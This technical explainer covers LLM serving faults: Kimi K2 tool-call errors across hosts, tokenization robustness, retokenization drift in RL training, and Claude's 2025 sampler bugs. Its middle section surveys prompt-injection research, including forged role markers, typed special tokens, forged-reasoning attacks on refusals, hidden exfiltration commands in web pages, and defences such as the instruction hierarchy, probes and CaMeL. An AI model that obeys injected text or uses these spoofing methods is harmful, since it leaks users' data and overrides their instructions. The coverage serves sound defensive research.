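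The model often copied the wrong identifier format from its prompt. If part of a conversation came from another system, the old tool calls might have identifiers such as `search:0`, and the model would imitate them. Moonshot's own service prevents this by renaming all old identifiers before the model runs. The engineer recommended that other hosts do the same and proposed a more tolerant parser for vLLM. Fixing the first two faults also made wrong identifiers less common, so some of the output errors had come from errors in building the prompt.

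### What the repairs achieved

After the repairs, the model attempted 1,325 tool calls on vLLM. The engineer's results table lists 1,007 of them (76 per cent) as valid and 318 as errors, while the text gives 971 and 316, perhaps from a different run. By either count, the number of valid calls had more than quadrupled.

The test also measures whether the model calls tools on the same requests as it does on Moonshot's service. Precision P is the share of the host's calls that match a call on Moonshot's service, and recall R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host reproduces. The test combines them into F1 = 2PR / (P + R). vLLM had a precision of 82 per cent and a recall of 85 per cent, which gives an F1 of about 84 per cent. These figures imply that it made about 240 extra calls and missed about 190. Some disagreement is normal because the sampler picks tokens at random, so even two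 runs on the same service will differ.

While investigating the remaining errors, vLLM's engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the current request did not offer. For example, it might call an image generator, `img_gen`, because the tool appeared earlier in the conversation. The engineer reports that Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to allow only the tools in the request.

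Suppose a request offers only `search` and `fetch`, and the model is about to write a tool's name, with probabilities of 0.90 for `img_gen`, 0.06 for `search` and 0.04 for `fetch`. (These numbers are invented, and each name is treated as one token.) Constrained decoding sets the probability of `img_gen` to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.10, which raises `search` to 0.6 and `fetch` to 0.4. The call will be valid, but if the user asked for a picture, neither tool will provide one. A constraint that takes effect only after the model has begun a tool call cannot make the model reply in text that no image tool is available.

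Moonshot's perfect score therefore measures its whole service, including the renaming and the Enforcer, not just the weights. A company that downloads Kimi K2 gets neither, so it may see many more invalid calls than Moonshot's results suggest, even if its copy of the weights is exact and its chat template works.

### How much hosts differ

Moonshot created the test because customers had no easy way to compare hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes the model's performance as inconsistent across vendors. The testing tool EvalScope includes a version with 2,000 requests for Kimi K2 Thinking, a variant that reasons before it answers. In one sample from EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a user shares screenshots of phone wallpaper and makes cryptic remarks, and the model has tools for searching the web and fetching pages. Moonshot's service replied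 in text instead of calling a tool, so a faithful host should usually reply in text too. A host needs an F1 of about 0.73 to pass.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* published results for several hosts and engines in November 2025. These are some of the figures for the September version of Kimi K2, the one the engineer tested:

| Host or engine | Calls attempted | Valid calls | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
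| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 928 | 73% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72% |

A high share of valid calls can hide other differences. Nebius had a higher share than vLLM but attempted only half as many calls. All the calls from another host, Groq, were valid and followed the required format, but its F1 was only about 70 per cent, well below vLLM's, which means the model there often differed from Moonshot's service in when it called a tool. The engines did better on Kimi K2 Thinking, with 96 per cent of calls valid on SGLang and 87 per cent on vLLM.

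In April 2026 Moonshot expanded its checks to six tests because many customers had reported strange benchmark scores. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong sampling settings caused many of these cases but not all of them, and differences between hosts were widespread.

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | A host that does not enforce the required sampling settings |
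| OCRBench (reading text in images) | Basic faults in image handling, within five minutes |
| MMMU Pro (questions with images) | Errors in preparing different kinds of image for the model |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Faults that build up over long answers |
| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or with invalid arguments |
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | Faults that appear when the model works as a coding agent |

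The mathematics test is meant to detect errors in the cache of earlier calculations and damage from storing the weights at lower precision. Short tests can miss these numerical faults, and similar faults affected Claude in 2025. Moonshot's service scores 98.4 on the test, which gives other hosts a target. A full evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but the announcement included only Moonshot's own scores.

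NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* is a more recent but narrower comparison, covering the company's own serving software, Dynamo. Kimi K2.6, though newer and more capable, was still sensitive to the software around it. It failed 22 of 36 tool-call tests on Dynamo 1.2, and NVIDIA attributed 21 of the failures to Dynamo. NVIDIA eliminated those errors in a later version of Dynamo, on which the model failed only two tests, neither because of Dynamo.

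Two hosts can also give similar results. In *Moonshot vs Fireworks for Kimi K3 frontend agents* (Wang, 2026), an agent recreated 20 web page designs three times with each host. Visual similarity to the designs differed by 0.004 between the hosts on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.058 in favour of Fireworks to 0.054 in favour of Moonshot. About 96 per cent of tool calls succeeded with either host. The sample is too small to show that the hosts are equivalent, and Moonshot's 2025 results had already shown no invalid calls with Fireworks.

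The problem extends beyond Kimi. A chart from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, compares hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on competition mathematics. The median score was 93.3 per cent at eight hosts but 80.0 per cent at Amazon. Groq and Azure had raised their scores to 93.3 per cent.

### Large changes that models tolerate

Leaving three items off the end of a prompt did great harm, but models can tolerate far more extensive changes to their input. A tokenizer normally splits a text in only one way, although its vocabulary allows many others. For example, it might encode "cat" as one token even though the vocabulary also contains "c", "a" and "t". In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models questions split in unusual ways that the models had not encountered in training. This changed the token numbers but not the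 text.

| Model | Performance kept with random splits | With single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The percentages are averages over 20 benchmarks. The models that scored higher with normal tokens were also more tolerant of unusual ones. Some unusual splits improved accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a number in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0. Grouping the digits from the right, as people do with commas, raised Llama's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent.

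This tolerance depends on the message format. Zheng and colleagues found that models without instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, produced gibberish when they received single characters. They then trained a small Llama model with different message formats. With a chat template, 79 per cent of the words in its answers were common English words. The figure fell to 7 per cent when they joined each instruction directly to its answer. Plain labels for question and answer worked about as well as the chat template, so the format had to separate the two turns but did not need special tokens.

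The researchers suggest that models treat unusual splits as misspellings. Llama repeated more than 90 per cent of oddly split words correctly, but it could barely distinguish them from misspelt words. A model without instruction training continues the text in the same apparently misspelt style. Instruction training teaches it to write a clean answer however badly the user spells.

Together with the Kimi K2 case, these results broadly support the prediction about small breaches. The most tolerant model lost less than a tenth of its performance when tokens were changed throughout a question, while Kimi K2 lost 83 per cent of its valid tool calls to the faults on vLLM, chiefly the missing opening of a turn. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ. Nobody has published a test of both changes on the same model, and the engineer did not report how many calls each repair recovered.

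The models tolerated unusual splits although nobody had designed or trained them to, which fits the theory less well. Perhaps ordinary misspellings in the training text prepared them indirectly, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

The amount of information lost may matter more than the number of tokens changed. An oddly split word still contains all its letters, and the surrounding words help identify it. When the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, little else in the prompt indicates that a reply should begin. If this is right, engineers should look for parts of the format that carry information found nowhere else. Attackers may also target these parts, for example by forging role markers.

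### Different tokens in use and in training

Unusual splits do little harm when a model answers a question, but they can disrupt its training. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a reward R, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. In a simple version, each update moves the weights in the direction

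```
R × ∇ Σ_t log p(y_t | prompt, y_1, ..., y_(t−1))
```

where y_t is the token at step t and ∇ gives the direction in which the sum grows fastest. This is correct on average only if the model itself chose the tokens y_t with those probabilities.

Many agents store only the text of an attempt, and the training software later converts it back into tokens. These tokens can differ from the ones the model generated, which vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* calls retokenization drift. For example, the model may generate "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", while the tokenizer splits the same text into "HAV" and "ING". The training update then rewards two tokens that the model never generated.

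Drift can also come from the parser and the chat template. Converting a parsed tool call back to text may change the spacing. Some parsers repair faulty JSON, so the training data no longer contains the model's mistake and training cannot correct it. The serving and training software may also use different templates for the same model.

Drift can make training unstable. Engineers often correct for small differences between the model that generated an attempt and the model being trained by reweighting each token by its probability under both. This correction fails with drift because the original and retokenized sequences may not have the same tokens in the same places. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM has therefore let developers request the original token numbers along with the text.

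Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) reduces the solution to never re-encoding tokens that the software has already decoded. The harness still decodes the model's output to find tool calls, but it keeps the original tokens for training. When a tool returns a result, the harness appends only the new tokens. To find them, it renders a dummy conversation with and without the result and takes the difference.

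This method works only if adding a result leaves all the earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face checked 19 model families and found that all but Qwen3 met this condition. Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning section before a tool call only if that call is in the last assistant message, so adding a tool result removes the section and changes the earlier tokens. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

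The rule does not work when a harness deliberately rewrites the conversation, as coding agents do when they replace old messages with a summary to save space. The model never generated the new history, so Hugging Face recommends training only on the tokens that follow the last rewrite. After a long task, that may leave a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

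## Role markers and text that arrives through tools

Kimi K2 lost most of its tool calls on vLLM mainly because software accidentally left role markers out of the prompt. Attackers can also exploit a model's dependence on the message format. Whether a prompt injection succeeds depends partly on how the model determines who wrote each part of its input.

### How models learn to rank instructions

The ranking in OpenAI's harmony format, from system messages down to tool results, is an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI researchers proposed training models on one in 2024, at first without a level for developers. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule formally. Let B_0 be the set of all possible responses, and let C_i be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, starting with the most trusted. Then

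```
B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i    if at least one response is in both sets
B_i = B_(i−1)          otherwise
```

and the model should choose a response from the last set. Suppose the weather assistant's developer requires answers of one sentence, and the user asks for an answer in Norwegian. The model can do both. If the forecast contains an instruction to answer in English, no response satisfies all three, so the model should ignore the forecast's instruction.

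The formula doesn't cover every case. If the forecast contains an instruction to recommend a certain website, the assistant could include the recommendation in its one Norwegian sentence without breaking any higher instruction. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) handles such cases less mechanically, by training models to consider whether a lower instruction supports the goals of the higher ones, which requires a judgement about what the user wants.

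Training data may not cover every kind of conflict either. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divided tasks into goals and constraints. They found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had no examples of two goals in conflict. Adding such examples made two small models follow the hierarchy better on tasks outside the training set, with little average effect on tasks without conflicts.

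Each exercise in OpenAI's training set has a trusted instruction (such as never to reveal a certain PIN), an empty slot for a less trusted message, and a short program that grades the response. A second model writes an attack for the slot, tries it on the model being trained, and revises it, up to a fixed number of attempts. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses that obey the trusted instruction. Some exercises contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, so the model cannot earn a high reward by refusing everything.

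Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way. Its average score for following the hierarchy rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent across 16 benchmarks, and its score against attacks by human testers rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. Its science and mathematics scores hardly changed, but its chat answers became slightly less appealing, beating those of an older model, o1, in 66 per cent of comparisons, down from 71 per cent before the training.

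This training makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular attack will fail. OpenAI calls robustness to prompt injection a "hard, open problem". Willison points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that 95 per cent is a failing grade in web security. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of resisting each attack, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

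A model that ranked roles perfectly would still fail if it attributed a sentence from the forecast to the user. A fault in either the tokenizer or the weights can cause this mistake.

### Typed text that becomes a real marker

In the weather example's invented format, token 9002 opens a user message. If an attacker types the characters of that marker into the forecast, a tokenizer that doesn't guard against this converts them to 9002. The model then receives the same token that opens a real user message. Training cannot solve this problem, because the input contains no trace of where the marker came from.

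In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that tokenizers can turn ordinary text into special tokens. In one example, a tokenizer turns the characters of the assistant marker for Microsoft's Phi-3 model into the single special token 32001. With a protective setting, it turns them into six ordinary tokens. Hugging Face added this setting to its software library in August 2023, but a year later many programs still lacked such protection.

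This remedy, called escaping, guarantees that outside text never produces a real marker, no matter how an attacker words it. It uses a few extra tokens when a text legitimately mentions a marker. The software must also encode outside text separately from its own markers. If a chat template first joins everything into one string, the tokenizer can no longer distinguish the template's markers from those in outside text.

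### Correct tokens, wrong role

With proper escaping, a simple program could find the author of any sentence by going back to the last role marker. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, note that a neural network with only two layers could do the same. But a model can get nearly all its training examples right without learning this method. In ordinary conversations, short requests usually come from users and JSON usually comes from tools, so style is a good guide to the role until a tool result contains text that sounds like a user.

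Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much models rely on style. For each model, they put 250 passages of web text into each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the role from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. Because the same text appeared in every role, the probe could learn only the effects of the markers. The probe gives each token a probability for each role, and they call the user probability "Userness" and the tool probability "Toolness".

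Next, they applied the probes to user messages from 200 real conversations, first with the correct markers and then with tool markers:

| Model | Userness with user markers | Userness with tool markers | Toolness with tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

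The models' activations still resembled those for user text despite the markers, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion. If the markers determined the role, Userness would fall to about 0 in the third column and Toolness would be close to 100 per cent in the fourth.

An experiment on harmful requests showed that the style of a text also affects how a model behaves. The researchers took 313 requests that six models almost always refuse and added to each a passage that argued for answering it, in the style of the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded 61 per cent of the time on average. When another model reworded the passages to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10 per cent, and the average probability that the probe assigned to the reasoning role fell from 79 to 29 per cent. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

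That experiment put the text in a user's message. Ye and colleagues also tested text that arrives through tools, by asking an agent to summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to send a secret file to an outside server. Over 1,000 attempts, they kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts in the group where the command had the lowest Userness and 70 per cent in the group where it had the highest. The surrounding text might also influence the model in other ways, such as by sounding more official, but Userness still predicted success among texts that claimed to come from the user.

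Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides markers, but their probes covered only four open models, with about 20 to 120 billion parameters. Edelman and colleagues got more varied results with newer models. They asked models whether a short piece of text came from a tool. In some conversations, the style was misleading. In others, the messages were random web text, and one contained imitation markers, which look like real markers but consist of ordinary tokens. Misleading style rarely caused errors in Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 made more errors with misleading style than with imitation markers.

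A model can respond to the structure of a message without distinguishing real special tokens from lookalikes, so escaping special tokens does not by itself stop forged messages. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) found that imitating chat templates raised the average success rate of attacks from 5.18 to 32.05 per cent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted injections, and from 15.13 to 45.90 per cent on InjecAgent, a similar test.

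### Whether better models have narrowed the problem

Newer models are good at resisting plain injected commands. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, nearly all the models followed such commands at most 2 per cent of the time. When the same commands came with forged reasoning, the rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent. The models had apparently learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to tell where a text comes from.

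Edelman and colleagues tested several 2026 models on malicious tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office. They gave each task once as a real request from the user and once inside a tool result, disguised as a user message in both style and format. The last column divides the second rate by the first:

| Model | Carried out for the user | Carried out from a tool result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
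| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

A ratio near 100 per cent means disguised requests worked about as well as the user's own. Claude Opus 5 carried out fairly few malicious tasks, but it did so no more often for the user than for an impostor. By this ratio, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. In a second test, all the tasks were harmless, so the models had little reason to refuse them. Disguised requests succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time with every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 per cent.

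These rates may overstate the danger to finished products, because the researchers let the attacker put any characters into a tool result, while some real tools filter or escape certain characters. The results still suggest that better models have reduced the problem much more for familiar attacks than for convincing impersonation.

Training a model against one form of impersonation may make it more vulnerable to another. Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer toy model that at first relied on style and ignored imitation markers. After they trained it to resist misleading style, it relied on markers instead but could not distinguish real ones from imitations. Highly optimized tolerance predicts that protecting a system against an anticipated perturbation will create a weakness elsewhere, as happened here. The evidence from a full-sized model is weaker, because Qwen3.5-27B was vulnerable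 to imitations of its own message format both before and after it was trained against misleading style.

Another remedy compares each token's true role, which is available to the serving engine, with the role the model assigns it internally. Edelman and colleagues trained a probe on conversations made of random tokens and used it to flag any tool result that the model's activations represented as user text. The probe separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly. Asking the model who wrote a text worked badly, because an attacker could include an instruction to give the wrong answer.

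The training method seems to matter. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports exploratory tests with probes trained on separate documents, as Ye and colleagues' probes were. These exploratory probes scored from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even a perfect role probe would miss an injection that influences the model without impersonating anyone. Role probes also need access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually lack.

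### Separating plans from untrusted text

Designers can keep untrusted text away from decisions instead of relying on a model to recognise it. Debenedetti and colleagues did this in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

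CaMeL uses two models. The first, the planner, sees the user's request but never the email. It writes a plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python, roughly like this:

```
message = read_latest_email()
bob = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", message, type=Address)
send_email(to=bob, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

A conventional program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It fetches the email and passes it to the second model, the reader, which has no tools and has to return an email address. The interpreter also tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from untrusted data inherits the tag:

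| Value | Source | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| `message` | An outside sender | No |
| `bob` | The reader's answer, based on `message` | No |
| Text of the reminder | The user's request | Yes |

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The planner never receives this instruction, and the plan has no step for forwarding mail. The reader may follow the instruction, but it can only return an address, which could still be the stranger's instead of Bob's. An earlier two-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, had no defence against this. In CaMeL, a policy can let `send_email` run only if the recipient is a known contact, and otherwise make the interpreter ask the user.

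CaMeL thus guarantees that text in the email cannot add a step to the plan, whatever the reader returns. The tags and policies then limit what the existing steps can do with the data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for an example plan that handles private notes and a public email. For every possible behaviour of the reader, the interpreter treats any answer based on the notes as private and blocks attempts to send it.

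An attacker can still influence choices within a plan. If the plan is to pay an invoice only when a web page shows that it is due, a false web page can trigger the payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a computer, calls this branch steering. Some of these attacks succeeded even after the researchers added further defences.

The plan can also give a document too much control. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test in which the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file's instructions required. With the security policies off, two injections succeeded. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the study but completed far fewer tasks.

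Combining several CaMeL agents creates another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected a coordinating agent to one agent that searched a database and another that sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. The coordinator put the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the entire request as coming from the user. An instruction hidden in the database therefore reached the planner, and the applicants' data went to an outside address. Each agent had separated its own plan from untrusted data, so the fault lay in the handoff between agents, as the theory of layered architectures predicts.

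Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 per cent with the separate channels. They ran these tests without security policies, so the figures reflect only the separation of plans from data.

CaMeL's main drawback is that it completes fewer tasks, because the planner has to choose the steps before it knows what the data contains. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a comparison on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it solved only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system that lets the model choose its next step after seeing each result, solved 59. On computer-use tasks, the adapted CaMeL design kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of large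 commercial models.

CaMeL also requires people to write and maintain policies, and users who receive too many approval requests may start to accept them without reading them. For people who combine tools from different suppliers, Willison recommends a cruder rule that no agent should have all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out.

CaMeL's results so far are consistent with the prediction that developers cannot stop hijacking in an open format without reducing what the tools can do. That may change as planners improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the strongest models lost only a modest share of their performance under their stricter version. Better models may therefore help most by making strict separation practical, since the separation does not depend on a model recognising an attack.

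### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

Karpathy compared typed special tokens to SQL injection, and the comparison is accurate for that fault. In both cases, software mistakenly converts data into commands, and encoding the data properly removes the fault completely.

A database can work out the instructions in a parameterised query before the data arrives. A language model has no parser that could do this, so the comparison with databases fails for role confusion. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges for them. Programmers can repair a conventional confused deputy, but David C thinks a language model will remain confusable.

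CaMeL restores part of what makes parameterised queries safe. Its interpreter parses the plan before it handles the email, which it treats only as data. Instructions and data still mix inside the model that reads the email, but that model cannot call tools. CaMeL still cannot protect a user who asks an agent to obey a stranger's document, just as parameterised queries cannot protect a website that deliberately runs any command its visitors type. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, four independently developed defences left much the same few cases unsolved, including one in which a document directs a payment.

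## Claude's serving faults of August and September 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three accidental faults in the software that served the models. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

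Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs. Customers can reach the models through Anthropic's service, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. From 26 August to 2 September, all three faults were active at once.

| Fault | Main period | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Unlikely tokens received high probabilities | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
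| The most likely token sometimes disappeared | 26 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |

The first fault sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a context window of one million tokens. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The postmortem does not explain why these servers gave worse answers.

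About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A low error rate can reach many users because each sends many messages. At an error rate of 0.8 per cent, a user would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one error after 45 independently routed requests. The actual routing was "sticky", though, so follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Misrouting was much rarer elsewhere, peaking at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock.

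The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers of Anthropic's own service. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. According to Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), Opus 4 and 4.1 had this problem for 56.5 hours. In a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), Anthropic attributed it to a new version of the serving software, which engineers had removed from Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output until 2 September, five days after Opus had recovered.

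Anthropic confirmed the third fault only for Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, also listed Sonnet 4 as affected. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they restored that model's old code as a precaution.

### How the most likely token disappeared

Claude's sampler uses a method called top-p sampling to avoid nonsensical output. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the highest-ranked ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of them at random. Suppose only three tokens, A, B and C, are possible, and the sampler loses A:

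```
Correct:    A 0.62    B 0.25                  C 0.13
A is lost:            B 0.25 / 0.38 = 0.66    C 0.13 / 0.38 = 0.34
```

The sampler should pick B a quarter of the time, but it now picks B two thirds of the time. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick A, but it always picks B.

The damage is greater when one token has nearly all the probability. If a line of code needs a closing bracket, the three candidate tokens might have probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. Without the first token, the sampler must pick one of two continuations that are almost surely wrong.

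Anthropic's engineers had first seen the top token disappear in December 2024. They later traced this to a mismatch between two numerical formats. The models calculate probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. TPUs do some calculations faster in fp32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits, so the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, may use fp32 for some steps and bf16 for others.

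In a simplified case, the most likely token has a probability of 0.62, which bf16 rounds to about 0.6211. If one step uses 0.6211 as the highest probability and another compares it with the unrounded 0.62, no token seems to reach the maximum, and the top token can drop out.

In December 2024 the engineers wrote a workaround for the case they had noticed, which occurred at a temperature of zero. In August 2025 they identified the mismatch and rewrote the sampling code to remove it. They also removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. They deployed the new code on 26 August.

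The workaround had also been hiding an unrelated fault. Claude's models are so large that each one runs on tens of chips or more, which makes it slow to sort the whole vocabulary by probability. The sampler therefore used approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds roughly the k most likely tokens. It was designed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they would hardly matter. But a compiler fault sometimes made the operation return completely wrong results, so the sampler could again drop the most likely token.

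This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a server processes together). It also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic replaced the approximate top-k operation with an exact one and moved some other calculations to fp32. During the investigation, the engineers found that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow, so they had been accepting the approximation's risk for little gain in speed.

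These faults support the prediction that parts added for efficiency become sources of failure. Optimisations for speed caused both the corrupted output and the lost tokens, and a change in load balancing made the routing error much worse. The faults give less support to the prediction that failures cluster where layers meet. The routing error occurred between the router and the servers, but the approximate top-k error was a miscalculation within the serving engine.

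### Why the tests missed the damage

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some outputs by hand and tried the change on a small part of its service. These checks did not reveal the degradation that users were reporting. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If the sampler inserts a wrong word into a calculation, the following sentences may correct it. This recovery can hide the sampler's fault from a benchmark that grades only the final answer, although users who read the whole answer can still see the wrong word.

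Benchmarks are also too noisy to detect rare faults. Suppose a model normally answers 80 per cent of 500 questions correctly. If the router sends 0.8 per cent of requests to the wrong servers and those requests all get wrong answers, the expected score falls to about 79.4 per cent. The standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, which is nearly three times the drop. The test would need about 16,000 questions for the drop to equal two standard errors. A test that bypassed the production router would not detect this fault, however many questions it contained.

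Users' reports didn't point to a single cause either, because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints surged on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the failures. Willison (2026) notes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that similar complaints about Claude Code in 2026 had causes in the harness.

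Some outside engineers thought Anthropic had relied on the wrong kind of test. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check a small piece of software against a known correct result. A unit test could check that the sampler never discards the most likely token. Unlike a benchmark score, it would not depend on the model's ability to recover from a mistake. But the test would have to run on TPUs, with many batch sizes and the surrounding operations in place, because the fault appeared only under some of these conditions.

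InfoQ also quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether using three hardware platforms was worth the drawbacks for users. The variety made diagnosis harder, but it may also have limited the damage. The second and third faults affected only TPU servers on Anthropic's own service, so customers of Bedrock and Vertex AI were unaffected by them. By contrast, the two computers on Ariane 5 ran the same software and failed together.

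Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they could catch routing errors.

### Outputs that change with server load

Even a serving engine without faults can give different answers to the same prompt at a temperature of zero, which makes a real fault harder to recognise. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

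The order of additions changes with batch size, because the software splits up the work differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so their requests can change a user's answer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead attributed the varying order to how a GPU schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejects that explanation, reporting that a GPU gave exactly the same result every time it repeated one matrix multiplication.

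The lab asked a Qwen3 model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different answers. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the main operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds, up from 26.

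Rounding changes the choice of token only when two candidates are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run, "have" led with 46.65 per cent to 46.64 for "know". One changed token can alter the rest of the answer.

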